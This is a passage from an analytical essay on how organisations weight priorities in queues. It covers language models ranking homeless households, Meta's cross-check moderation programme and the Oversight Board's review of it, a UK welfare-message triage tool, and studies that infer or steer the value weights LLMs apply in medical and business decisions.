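An outsider could examine the weights, classes or objective in all these rules. A caseworker could instead give a language model two files and ask which household should come first. Pokharel and colleagues tested this in *Street-Level AI*, using VI-SPDAT answers from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. They kept the confidential files on their own computers, which limited them to two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and deepseek-llm-7b-chat.

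The researchers gave each language model the full answers of two households at a time, and the model chose one for transitional housing, leaving the other with emergency shelter. The instructions mentioned need and available resources but did not define need or specify how much any answer should count. The researchers collected choices for about 40% of all possible pairs and turned them into a ranking with a method closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. They did this twice for each language model.

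The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last two columns compare each of a model's two rankings with the official VI-SPDAT score.

| | Llama: first and second run | DeepSeek: first and second run | Llama and official score | DeepSeek and official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
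| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

For young people, DeepSeek's two rankings had almost nothing in common. Llama tended to rank households with high official scores slightly lower, while DeepSeek ranked them slightly higher.

The official score is a doubtful guide, so a model that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. Pokharel and colleagues checked how well each ranking matched the households that actually received intensive help. The VI-SPDAT ranked a household that received this help above one that did not 69% of the time for single adults, but only 53% for families and 51% for young people. Random ranking would give 50%. Llama reached 62% for single adults, and DeepSeek 51% to 52%. For families and young people, both models scored between 51% and 54%. The researchers still defend the official score because it came out of a political process in which communities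 decided whom to help first.

Differences between two runs of the same model are harder to excuse. The researchers inferred the weights behind each ranking by working out which answers best explained it, and the weights changed from run to run. Among single adults, sleeping in a car moved people in opposite directions in Llama's two rankings. A service that adopted such a ranking would have no fixed set of weights to publish or defend.

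The researchers also gave ten published pairs of household profiles to eight other models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. These models usually gave the same answer when asked about a pair again. But when given only the facts about each household, they favoured the household at higher risk of returning in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. Laypeople had done much the same in an earlier experiment with these pairs.

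When the models were given only the predicted risks, seven consistently favoured the household less likely to return, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the one more likely to return in 94% of its answers. A service that switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to one of the others could therefore reverse its priorities without anyone deciding to.

### Telling the model what vulnerability means

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, the same researchers returned to the St. Louis records with more precise instructions. They told the models that the more vulnerable household is the one more likely to need homelessness services again within two years, even if it gets help now. They also asked for a short reason with each decision, having found that this made the answers more consistent. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct again, along with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

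This study asks whether the models are consistent, not whether they agree with the official score. One test compares the rankings from two runs. The other looks for circles within a run, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The researchers measure these with a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of circles / largest possible number of circles)

A model with no circles scores 1. A model that answered at random would make circles in about a quarter of all groups of three and score close to 0. The results for the 698 families were as follows.

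| | ζ | Groups of three that form a circle | Pairs in the same order in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | **0.87** | **3.4%** | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.82 | 4.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 5.2% | **96.5%** |

These rankings are far more stable than those in the first study. Both studies used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same records and the same share of pairs, so the model alone cannot explain its earlier instability. The definition of vulnerability probably helped by giving the model an objective, but the request for reasons and other changes to the procedure may also have mattered. All the models in both studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

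Qwen contradicted itself most within each run, yet its rankings were the most similar from run to run. Each family's place depended on about 280 comparisons, so many contradictions cancelled out. When the researchers compared the same share of pairs among fewer households, which meant fewer comparisons per household, circular judgments were about as common but the rankings were less stable. A service could therefore make a ranking look more dependable by running more comparisons, even if the judgments behind it were no better.

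Although these rankings are stable, rerunning or switching the model would still change which families get a home. Suppose there are places for 70 of the 698 families and the scores behind each ranking are roughly normally distributed. About five of the 70 would lose their places if the service ran Qwen again, and about nine would if it switched to either of the other models. A simple points total would give each family the same score every time.

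Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect a model that is biased in the same way every time. Like a target variable, the definition specifies what the model should predict, but not how much weight to give a jail record or a missed answer. A family that loses a place under the VI-SPDAT can ask someone to recount its points. Under a language model, it could ask for the written reason, but in this study the reason sometimes supported the household that the model had turned down. The researchers used a second language model to work out which answer to count.

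## Meta's cross-check queue: weighing the company's own exposure

Hospitals, tax agencies and housing services gave weight to money or to outcomes for the people in their queues. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also given weight to the trouble a mistake would cause the company. Its cross-check programme gives some posts extra human review before Meta removes them. When outside reviewers studied the programme, Meta was acting against content about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Cross-check handled only several thousand reviews a day in late 2021.

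### How cross-check became public

Facebook, as the company was then called, started cross-check in 2013 and mentioned it in a blog post in July 2018, as The Desk (2021) points out. The Oversight Board, a group of outsiders that the company set up to review its content decisions, first heard of it in 2021. The company described the programme only after the Board, which was considering the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, asked whether those accounts had received special treatment.

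In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, some of whom were immune from enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Facebook XCheck Reveals Celebs, Politicians Get Special Treatment, 'Immunity' From Content Enforcement*. Later that month Facebook asked the Oversight Board to review the programme. The Board agreed in October and publicly rebuked the company for failing to tell it about the laxer treatment of prominent users, as Hou reported in *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program* (2021).

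The Oversight Board published the result of its review, *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, in December 2022. Meta answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions fully and 11 partly, and did not answer the other five. It cited privacy law in refusing to name the accounts on its lists, so the Board had to judge the lists from limited data about each entry, such as its country and type.

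### Two routes to a second look

The first route depends on who is posting. Meta keeps lists of accounts. When its software or a reviewer decides that a listed account's post breaks the rules, the post stays up until it has had further human review. A regional team looks first. If that team also finds a violation, the post goes to a more specialised team, which can make exceptions, such as for newsworthy posts. A few cases go on to Meta's senior leaders.

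A listed post can go through five reviews, including the initial detection, but a single finding in its favour ends the process. This gives rule-breaking posts several chances to stay up by mistake. If each reviewer wrongly cleared one such post in ten, two independent reviews would clear 19% of them and four would clear 34%.

Meta added the second route in 2021 and opened it to all users by early 2022. A program called the cross-check ranker scores every flagged post on five factors.

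| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Topic sensitivity | Whether the subject is trending or sensitive |
| Enforcement severity | How serious the penalty would be |
| False positive probability | How likely it is that the post breaks no rule |
| Predicted reach | How many people are likely to see the post |
| Entity sensitivity | How sensitive the account is, based largely on the lists |

Posts with high scores join a queue and stay up while they wait. If no reviewer gets to a post within two to four days, Meta carries out its original decision, which usually means removing it.

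Reviewers had to handle posts from listed accounts first and gave ranked posts whatever time was left. Listed accounts were therefore a strict priority class, like the first class in Moon and Guha's housing example, and the ranker ordered only the posts that came after theirs.

The review results do not support this priority. Reviewers found no violation in about 80% of the ranked posts they checked in early 2022, and about 70% that spring. For listed posts, the share ranged from 30% to 90%, depending on the period. Extra review was more reliably useful for ranked posts, yet these were the posts that Meta removed when reviewers ran out of time.

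### What Meta has revealed about the weights

Meta has not published numerical weights, but the Oversight Board reports that topic sensitivity and entity sensitivity count most. Entity sensitivity depends partly on how much backlash Meta expects if it removes something by mistake. Meta's "extremely high severity" tag corresponds to a risk of "escalation at the highest levels (CEO, COO)". This is reputational exposure in the sense used in the opening section, meaning embarrassment to the deciding body rather than harm to the user's standing.

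The same considerations influenced which accounts were on the lists, so Meta's exposure counted twice. It gave some accounts strict priority and raised the scores of posts in the other queue.

This invented example illustrates the effect of such a weight. Meta's software has flagged four posts, and reviewers have time to check only two before the company removes the rest. "Harm" is the damage to people if Meta wrongly removes the post, scored from 0 to 100. Expected harm is that score multiplied by the chance that removal would be a mistake. The last column combines expected harm and the account's prominence, each with a weight of 0.5.

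| Post | Harm | Chance of a mistake | Expected harm | Prominence | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: where to find clean water after a flood | 90 | 80% | **72** | 10 | 41 |
| Local reporter: photo from a war zone | 80 | 70% | **56** | 25 | 40.5 |
| Film star: holiday picture | 20 | 60% | 12 | 95 | **53.5** |
| Drinks company: prize draw | 10 | 90% | 9 | 80 | **44.5** |

If only expected harm counts, reviewers check the nurse's and the reporter's posts. If expected harm and prominence count equally, they check the film star's and the drinks company's posts instead. As the weight on prominence rises from zero, the film star's post replaces the reporter's at about 0.39, and the drinks company's post replaces the nurse's at about 0.47.

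### Who was listed, and how long posts stayed up

About 660,000 users and other entities were on the lists in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included politicians, publishers, celebrities, human rights defenders and people whose posts about major events were going viral. Meta also listed valuable advertisers "to protect revenue".

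A dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were enrolled in cross-check, and a business could qualify by spending or earning enough on Meta's apps. But Meta had no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders in each country, and relied on what individual employees knew.

The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed entities, and they produced 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. Average revenue per person there was about three times as high as in Europe and 12 times that in Asia-Pacific. The Board saw this as evidence that financial incentives shaped the programme. Meta's employees may also have known more people to list in the company's home market.

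Decisions on listed posts took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said the long waits were mostly for low-severity cases. But it also told the Board that posts get most of their views when they are fresh, so a late removal does little to limit the harm.

The best-known example is the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views, according to press reports the Board cites. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the content but did not impose the normal penalty of disabling Neymar's account.

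The invented queue leaves out this kind of harm because it counts only the damage from wrongful removal. If the film star's picture showed somebody else without consent, leaving it up while it awaited review would protect the star but harm that person. An objective based on harm to people would have to count the damage from wrongly leaving posts up as well as from wrongly removing them.

### Business interests and human rights

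The Board found cross-check "more directly structured and calibrated to satisfy business concerns" than to protect vulnerable and important voices, which Meta had claimed was its purpose. Meta had told the Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, because of "the perception of censorship".

Meta defends the programme by pointing to the damage wrongful removals can do. A mistake involving a popular page affects its followers as well as its owner, and one involving a very large group can affect millions. Cross-check also covers journalists in conflict zones and people who share hateful posts to condemn them. Listed accounts must follow the same rules as everyone else, and the extra review is meant to apply those rules accurately.

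This is a good argument for giving weight to the size of an audience. In the invented queue, the film star's fans might lose enough to justify putting the picture ahead of the reporter's photo, although its harm score would have to rise from 20 to more than 93. But the ranker already counts predicted reach separately, so a large audience cannot also justify a heavy weight on entity sensitivity unless Meta can show that an account's status is evidence of harm not captured by reach. Status might be such evidence for a dissident whose opponents file false complaints, but a senior executive's likely involvement is weaker evidence of harm to users.

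The Board accepted that a system to prevent mistakes could be useful. It also said that Meta may list users who pose "a special reputational risk to the company". But it objected that these users competed with journalists and activists for the same reviewers, and that Meta presented a business safeguard as a protection for human rights.

It therefore recommended separate queues, or at least a clear order of priority, and said that posts important for human rights should come first. It also said that business partners who often broke the rules should lose their protection, and that Meta should remove or hide the most harmful posts while they waited for review. With separate reviewers, the nurse's post would not have to wait behind posts that could embarrass Meta, so nobody would need to agree on how much weight to give embarrassment.

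### What Meta accepted, refused and changed

Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It refused five and said it would study the feasibility of one. The table shows its answers to the recommendations that most affect the order of the queue or the public's ability to check it.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Separate business lists from human rights lists | Accepted in part |
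| Keep business considerations out of human rights reviews | Accepted in part |
| Consider reserving some expert reviewers' time for ranked posts | Accepted in part |
| Stop running the programme with a backlog | Accepted |
| Act at once on potentially severe violations | Accepted |
| Let users apply to join the lists | Refused |
| Publicly mark listed politicians, businesses and media | Refused |
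| Publish the views that rule-breaking posts gain while waiting | Refused |

Meta argued that it could not always separate its business interests from human rights, because freedom of expression serves both. It also said that marking accounts would make them targets and encourage abuse of the system. That worry is reasonable for naming individual accounts, but it does not apply to publishing a total number of views. Without that total, outsiders cannot compare the harm from cross-check's delays with the benefit of preventing mistakes.

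According to an undated Oversight Board report, Meta later cleared the backlog for listed accounts and cut a list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. Users can now ask Meta to keep them off the cross-check lists, though the company will not confirm whether they were ever listed.

In March 2025 Meta consulted the Oversight Board about extending cross-check to more users. Turner (2025) says in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that this led Meta to invest more in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a decision to further reviewers and follows the majority. Meta says the number of reviews depends on factors such as how fast a post is spreading, how many people have seen it and how much harm it could do. None of these examples measures embarrassment to the company, so if they are typical, the expansion gives more weight to the people affected.

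Cross-check can still miss important accounts. On 17 October 2026, during nationwide protests, Meta took down the main Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and organisers could not post again until more than three hours after it disappeared, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). Meta called the suspension an error and said that very frequent posting can trigger its automated systems.

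Three days later the Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why No Kings accounts were not in cross-check. An account like this belonged on the lists whether the objective was to limit harm or to limit Meta's own exposure, because silencing a protest group shortly before the midterm elections hurt its supporters and embarrassed Meta.

### A queue that scores only the message

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a message queue that doesn't factor in who the sender is. Recipients of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can message their case managers through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, published in October 2025, describes a tool that checks about 2 million of these messages a month for signs that someone is at risk of harm.

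The tool searches each message for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights and estimates the probability that the message is urgent. If the result is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. Staff used to add these flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

In 2024 the tool caught 79.7% of urgent messages, and 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. For every 1,000 urgent messages, it therefore flagged 797, missed 203 and raised about 4,400 false alarms. The threshold works like a weight, because it determines how many false alarms DWP accepts to catch one more urgent message. A high number is easy to defend here because a false alarm takes a little of a case manager's time, while a missed message could leave someone in danger for longer. Staff still read every message, but those without a flag have to wait.

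The model uses only the text, so a claimant whose case is in the newspapers gets no extra points. But it also relies on a flawed proxy for urgency, because DWP trained it on flags from staff who had marked only messages with particular key words. The training data may therefore treat a plea for help in other words as not urgent. If DWP used the same flags to test the model, it probably catches less than 79.7% of urgent messages.

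### When embarrassment can stand in for harm

DWP would also be embarrassed if somebody died after it overlooked their message. That embarrassment would result from the harm and might be nearly as great whoever the person was, so a ranking by exposure could come close to a ranking by harm. But Meta's exposure depends much more on whether the user can reach an executive or start a public controversy. The nurse can do neither, even though people's need for clean water is just as great.

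An organization's own interest can serve as a proxy for harm to others if the two are correlated across everyone in the queue and the organization has no better measure of the harm. Meta could test this with a random sample of removals, much as the IRS uses random samples to test its audit methods. Reviewers who cannot see whose posts they are judging would assess whether each removal was wrong and how much damage it would do. Analysts could then check whether entity sensitivity helps predict that damage after accounting for reach and the other factors. In 2022, Meta had not shown the Board that it even tracked whether cross-check's decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

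Complaints and headlines would be a poor substitute for a random sample. If prominent users receive better protection because they can complain loudly, the remaining mistakes mainly affect people whose complaints Meta is less likely to hear. Meta could then see few scandals and conclude that its weights were working, even while it wrongly removed posts like the nurse's.

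## Language models: unwritten weights and written instructions

Meta's engineers chose the five factors in the cross-check ranker, but a language model asked which of two people to help first may use factors that nobody chose. It answers from patterns it learned in training, as the small models did when they ranked homeless households. Researchers can still infer implied weights from its answers, much as economists did with PROGRESA's ranking. They can also write the weights into the model's instructions and check whether its answers follow them.

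### From choices to weights

To recover weights, researchers describe options whose facts differ in known ways, record which option the model picks, and fit a formula to the picks. The usual formula adds up the differences between two options, A and B:

log-odds of picking A = w1 × (A's lead on fact 1) + w2 × (A's lead on fact 2) + …

The odds are the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B, and the log-odds are their logarithm. This is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney survey, except that each option's score now comes from the facts about that option.

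Suppose a city office tests a model on pairs of applicants who are identical except where stated. If A is 10 points sicker than B, the model picks A 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If A is 10 points poorer, it picks A 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1. The logarithms of 4 and 1.5 are 1.39 and 0.41, so a point of illness counts about 3.4 times as much as a point of poverty. When A is 10 points sicker and B is 10 points poorer, the formula gives odds of 4 to 1.5, meaning the model would pick A 73% of the time. If it picks A 95% of the time instead, it is not just adding up the two facts, and the weights describe it badly.

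The facts also have to vary independently. If every ill applicant in the test is poor, nobody can tell whether the model responded to illness or poverty.

### Choosing a doctor

Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, met this condition by inventing family doctors and drawing almost every fact about them at random. They gave a model five doctors at a time and had it choose one for a patient. The main test had 3,024 such sets. Together, the main test and its variations produced 40,068 usable answers from seven models: GPT-4o mini and six small models that anyone can download.

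With five doctors to choose from, each has a 20% chance of being chosen on average. The table shows how far a single change moved that chance, and the fee cut that would have had the same effect.

| Change to one doctor's details | Change in chance (percentage points) | Equivalent fee cut |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | **+31.4** | $157 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | |
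| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| Video appointments available | +2.8 | $14 |
| A woman's name instead of a man's | +2.5 | $13 |
| First in the list instead of a later place | +2.3 | $11 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 | $10 |
| Part of a university hospital system | +0.3 | $2 |

Reputation here means the doctor's own standing with patients, and it outweighed everything else. Gillani and Baig put the rating's share of total importance at 37.7% and the fee's at 24.1%, but those shares depend on the ranges they tested. If fees had run from $90 to $500, the fee would probably have looked more important, just as a wider spread gives a column more influence in a weighted score. The dollar figures are also rough, because they assume that each extra dollar matters equally. A doctor actually lost 14.5 points for the first $50 added to the fee and only 5.6 for the next $50.

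The weights also changed with the patient. The higher rating was worth $366 when the patient was new in town but $47 when the patient had no insurance and was paying the bill. That seems sensible, and it means a single "weight on ratings" averages over patients with different needs.

Doctors with Hispanic, South Asian or Black names gained 1.3 to 2.9 points over doctors with White names. Results also varied between names within the same group, so these effects may partly reflect particular names. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave. A patient reading the reasons would have learned about the ratings and fees, but nothing about the names and very little about the order of the list.

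In a pilot, four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, picked doctors rated 4.7 about 40% of the time and doctors rated 3.9 almost never. The pilot tested each model on only 50 sets, under looser conditions, which is enough to confirm that the models favor higher ratings but not to draw conclusions about the effect of names.

### Four values in fifty dilemmas

Values such as respect for a patient's wishes are harder to vary than a doctor's rating, which is a number on a card, because somebody must first decide which choice expresses which value. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with the help of a language model and had physicians review them. Every dilemma offers two defensible recommendations. In one dilemma, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain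 want treatment to continue, and the choice is between intensive care and comfort care.

The researchers used four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). They marked each recommendation +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates the value and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting one recommendation's marks from the other's gives four differences, Δ, each between −2 and 2. The formula is then

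log-odds of the first recommendation = wA·ΔA + wB·ΔB + wN·ΔN + wJ·ΔJ

In January 2026 the researchers gave every case to each of 12 models ten times. They also asked 25 US physicians to decide each case once. They converted the fitted weights into shares that add up to 100%.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | **43.7%** | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
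| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | **35.5%** | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | **52.6%** | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | **44.5%** |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | **67.6%** | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Ten of the 12 models, all but Mistral Large and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, weighted the four values unequally by a standard statistical test. Only 11 of the 25 physicians did so by the same test. This does not show that models have firmer priorities, because the test counts a model's ten answers to a case as separate evidence, although they are usually identical, while each physician gives one answer. The test therefore makes the models' weights look more certain than 50 cases can justify.

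The shares also exaggerate the differences between weights, because the conversion uses an exponential that enlarges small gaps. GPT 5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy, but the underlying weights differ by only 0.63. If one recommendation is a step better for beneficence and the other a step better for autonomy, the formula predicts that GPT 5.2 will choose the first about 65% of the time. Yet in 80% of the cases, it gave the same answer at least nine times in ten. It must have consistently chosen the recommendation that was better for beneficence in some cases and the other recommendation in others, for reasons that the four marks do not capture.

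The marks are open to dispute. When eight physicians marked the cases again without seeing the original marks, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then refitted the weights to the same model answers using the new marks. The top value stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two. The comparison with physicians changed less. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained the closest to the physicians, and GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro remained the furthest from them.

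The difference in consistency between physicians and models can be seen without fitted weights. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. A patient with such a case could get a different answer from a second doctor, but asking the same model again would usually give the same answer. A hospital that relied on one model would resolve nearly all its contested cases the way that model does.

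### Equal shares or greatest need

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, applied the same four values to 208 invented cases of rare disease, where a single treatment can cost over $2 million. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case set two of the values against each other. When justice was one of the two, each model chose it in 57% to 70% of cases, a higher rate than for any other value.

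Zhao and colleagues divided justice into helping those in greatest need, removing unfair barriers, sharing resources equally, and doing the most good overall. Most of the justice choices fell under equal sharing. They conclude that the models give too little weight to need, which would be worrying for patients whose illness is severe and expensive to treat.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. Equal sharing is defined by whether a costly therapy takes too much of a limited budget, so a model that avoids expensive treatments would score highly on equality. The published head-to-head comparisons test justice against other values, but none of them tests equality against need. A better test would have the model allocate one scarce treatment between two patients, one much sicker than the other, with a lottery as an option.

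The choices also varied with the decision-maker named in the case. For three GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when the case named an individual as when it named a committee. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but they did not vary the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same. Of the 357 GPT answers to cases with a justice option and a labelled decision-maker, 324 came from committee cases. The models may have chosen autonomy less often in committee cases because the alternative was usually justice, which they tended to choose anyway. They also collected only one answer from each model for each case, so they could not measure how much the answers would vary by chance.

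### Putting a number on a mistake

None of these models had instructions about how much each value should count. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, supplied some. They studied emergency triage, where a model can miss a patient who needs hospital or send one who does not. If missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should send a patient to hospital whenever

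chance of an emergency > 1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is about 9% at a ratio of 10 to 1, 17% at 5 to 1, and 50% at 1 to 1. A patient with a 12% chance of an emergency should therefore go to hospital at 10 to 1 but not at 5 to 1.

The researchers asked each model for the chance of an emergency in one conversation and for a recommendation in another. The chance at which a model's recommendation switches shows the ratio it applies. This method distinguishes poor medical judgment from an unwelcome trade-off. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) develops this distinction more generally.

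An earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, shows why the distinction matters. The service recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital. Yamin and colleagues ran the same cases on GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the service, and found that its estimates ranked patients by risk very well. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from a high threshold for sending people to hospital. With reasoning set to high and no stated ratio, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the same emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital.

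The researchers then told each model in ordinary language how many times more serious one mistake was than the other, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with little reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to them with reasoning turned down or off, but followed them well with it on. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A hospital that wrote "100 times worse" might get a much milder preference and would not know unless it checked.

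Stating a ratio of 5 or 10 raised the share of clear emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. A change of weights alone would lower the threshold, which should also let in more false alarms, so the instruction probably also made the model's recommendations more consistent with its own estimates. The result needs a larger test, because the 64 clear emergencies amount to about four different medical situations. Each case appears in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex. On a wider set, with 640 cases counted as emergencies, the improvement was about 30%.

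A hospital could also ask the model only for the chance of an emergency and have ordinary software apply the threshold. The weighing would then happen outside the model, and the ratio would be exact and open to inspection. Most of the models' estimates were poorly calibrated, so an estimate of 10% did not reliably mean that one patient in ten had an emergency. Yamin and colleagues show that a hospital can correct for this by choosing the threshold on cases its own clinicians have reviewed.

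A stated ratio changes the cut-off but not the order of patients. If a department has 20 beds and fills them in order of risk, the same 20 people get beds at any ratio. To change who comes first, the instructions have to state how much each kind of outcome counts relative to the others.

### Describing priorities in words

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tried this with an invented firm and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as its manager. In each of 1,000 decisions, the manager chose a wage, a price and output level, or an amount of effort on projects that benefit society. Every option came with its effect, in numbers, on shareholders, employees, customers and society. The researchers inferred the weights from the choices, using a formula for the firm's overall success:

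U = (θ1·W1^ρ + θ2·W2^ρ + θ3·W3^ρ + θ4·W4^ρ)^(1/ρ)

W is a group's gain and θ is its weight. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. Lower values of ρ make it harder for one group's gain to make up for another's loss.

The manager first decided without any context. Foster and Rawski then described the firm and its aims in the manager's instructions, which they call implicit framing. For what they call "explicit alignment", they trained the manager further on 10,000 examples of the choice that a given set of weights would favour. They did not test a prompt that listed the weights.

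| | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Described as profit-maximising | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Trained on 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Described as balancing all groups | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Trained on 0.25 each | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Described as a non-profit | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
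| Trained on 0 / 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Describing the firm as profit-maximising removed nearly all the weight on customers and society but slightly raised the weight on employees. (The paper's text reports a fall for employees, but its estimates show a rise.) Even after training on profit alone, the manager gave employees more than a quarter of the weight.

The two methods can be compared by the share of total weight that ended up with the wrong groups, taking the training weights as the target. For the three kinds of firm, that share was 43%, 26% and 30% with the descriptions, and 27%, 10% and 21% with training. The manager with no context was 22% away from equal weights, so telling it to balance everyone's interests did slightly worse than telling it nothing. The comparison is rough, since the descriptions didn't include the target weights and ρ differed between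 the fits, but it suggests that a phrase like "balance all stakeholders" may change very little in a small model.

Steering language models with written descriptions has a longer history in medical triage. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 scenarios around six traits of a decision-maker, such as fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who behaved well. Each prompt defined one trait and asked the model to show a high or low level of it. Without these instructions, Llama 2 13B picked the "high" option 49% of the time. With them, it picked the requested option 80% of the time when asked for a high level and 76% when asked for a low one.

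Those figures rose to 83% and 86% when the researchers asked for five answers under the requested level and five under its opposite, and counted the opposite ones as votes against. Falcon 7B followed the prompts no more often than it ignored them. The scenarios tested one trait at a time, so they show that a model can identify the fairer option, but not how many lives it would give up for fairness.

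In an example from a later project, *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. With the injuries unchanged, the model treats the thief first by default and the other person first when told to value moral desert.

Other researchers have replaced "high" and "low" with numbers. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) sets a target between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes and selects the answer whose estimated scores come closest to those targets. A fairness target of 0.7 specifies how fair the answer should be but, unlike a weight, doesn't specify how much fairness to trade for something else.

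*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses weights in prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains models to respond to them. The accompanying message includes the instruction "When objectives conflict, prefer the ones with higher weights." Taken literally, this turns the weights into strict priority classes, since harmlessness would win every conflict at 51% just as it does at 80%. The percentages also lack units. A clinician can count both events in "One missed emergency is as bad as ten unnecessary visits", but nobody has defined one unit of harmlessness, so the percentages are no more precise than words.

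### When written principles conflict

AI companies mostly state their values in words. A model specification is a document of principles, such as being helpful or assuming good intentions, that a company trains its models to follow. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where such principles conflict. The project came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

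The team started from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations. It paired them and generated more than 300,000 requests in which serving one value would mean giving up some of the other. In one request, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural areas less than rich cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

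The researchers scored answers from 12 models on a scale from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke at least one principle 5 to 13 times as often on requests where the 12 models disagreed strongly. Sometimes the principles contradicted each other. If a user asks for risky information that has a legitimate research use, "assume best intentions" supports answering and the safety rules support refusing. The specification gave no relative weights for the two, and the models seemed to choose between them arbitrarily.

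In other cases the wording was open to interpretation. Three language models acting as judges agreed only moderately on which answers complied (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One judge accepted an answer that challenged the user's request, because the specification allows a "conscientious employee" to object. Another wrote that the user had only asked the model to rework a text, which the specification permits.

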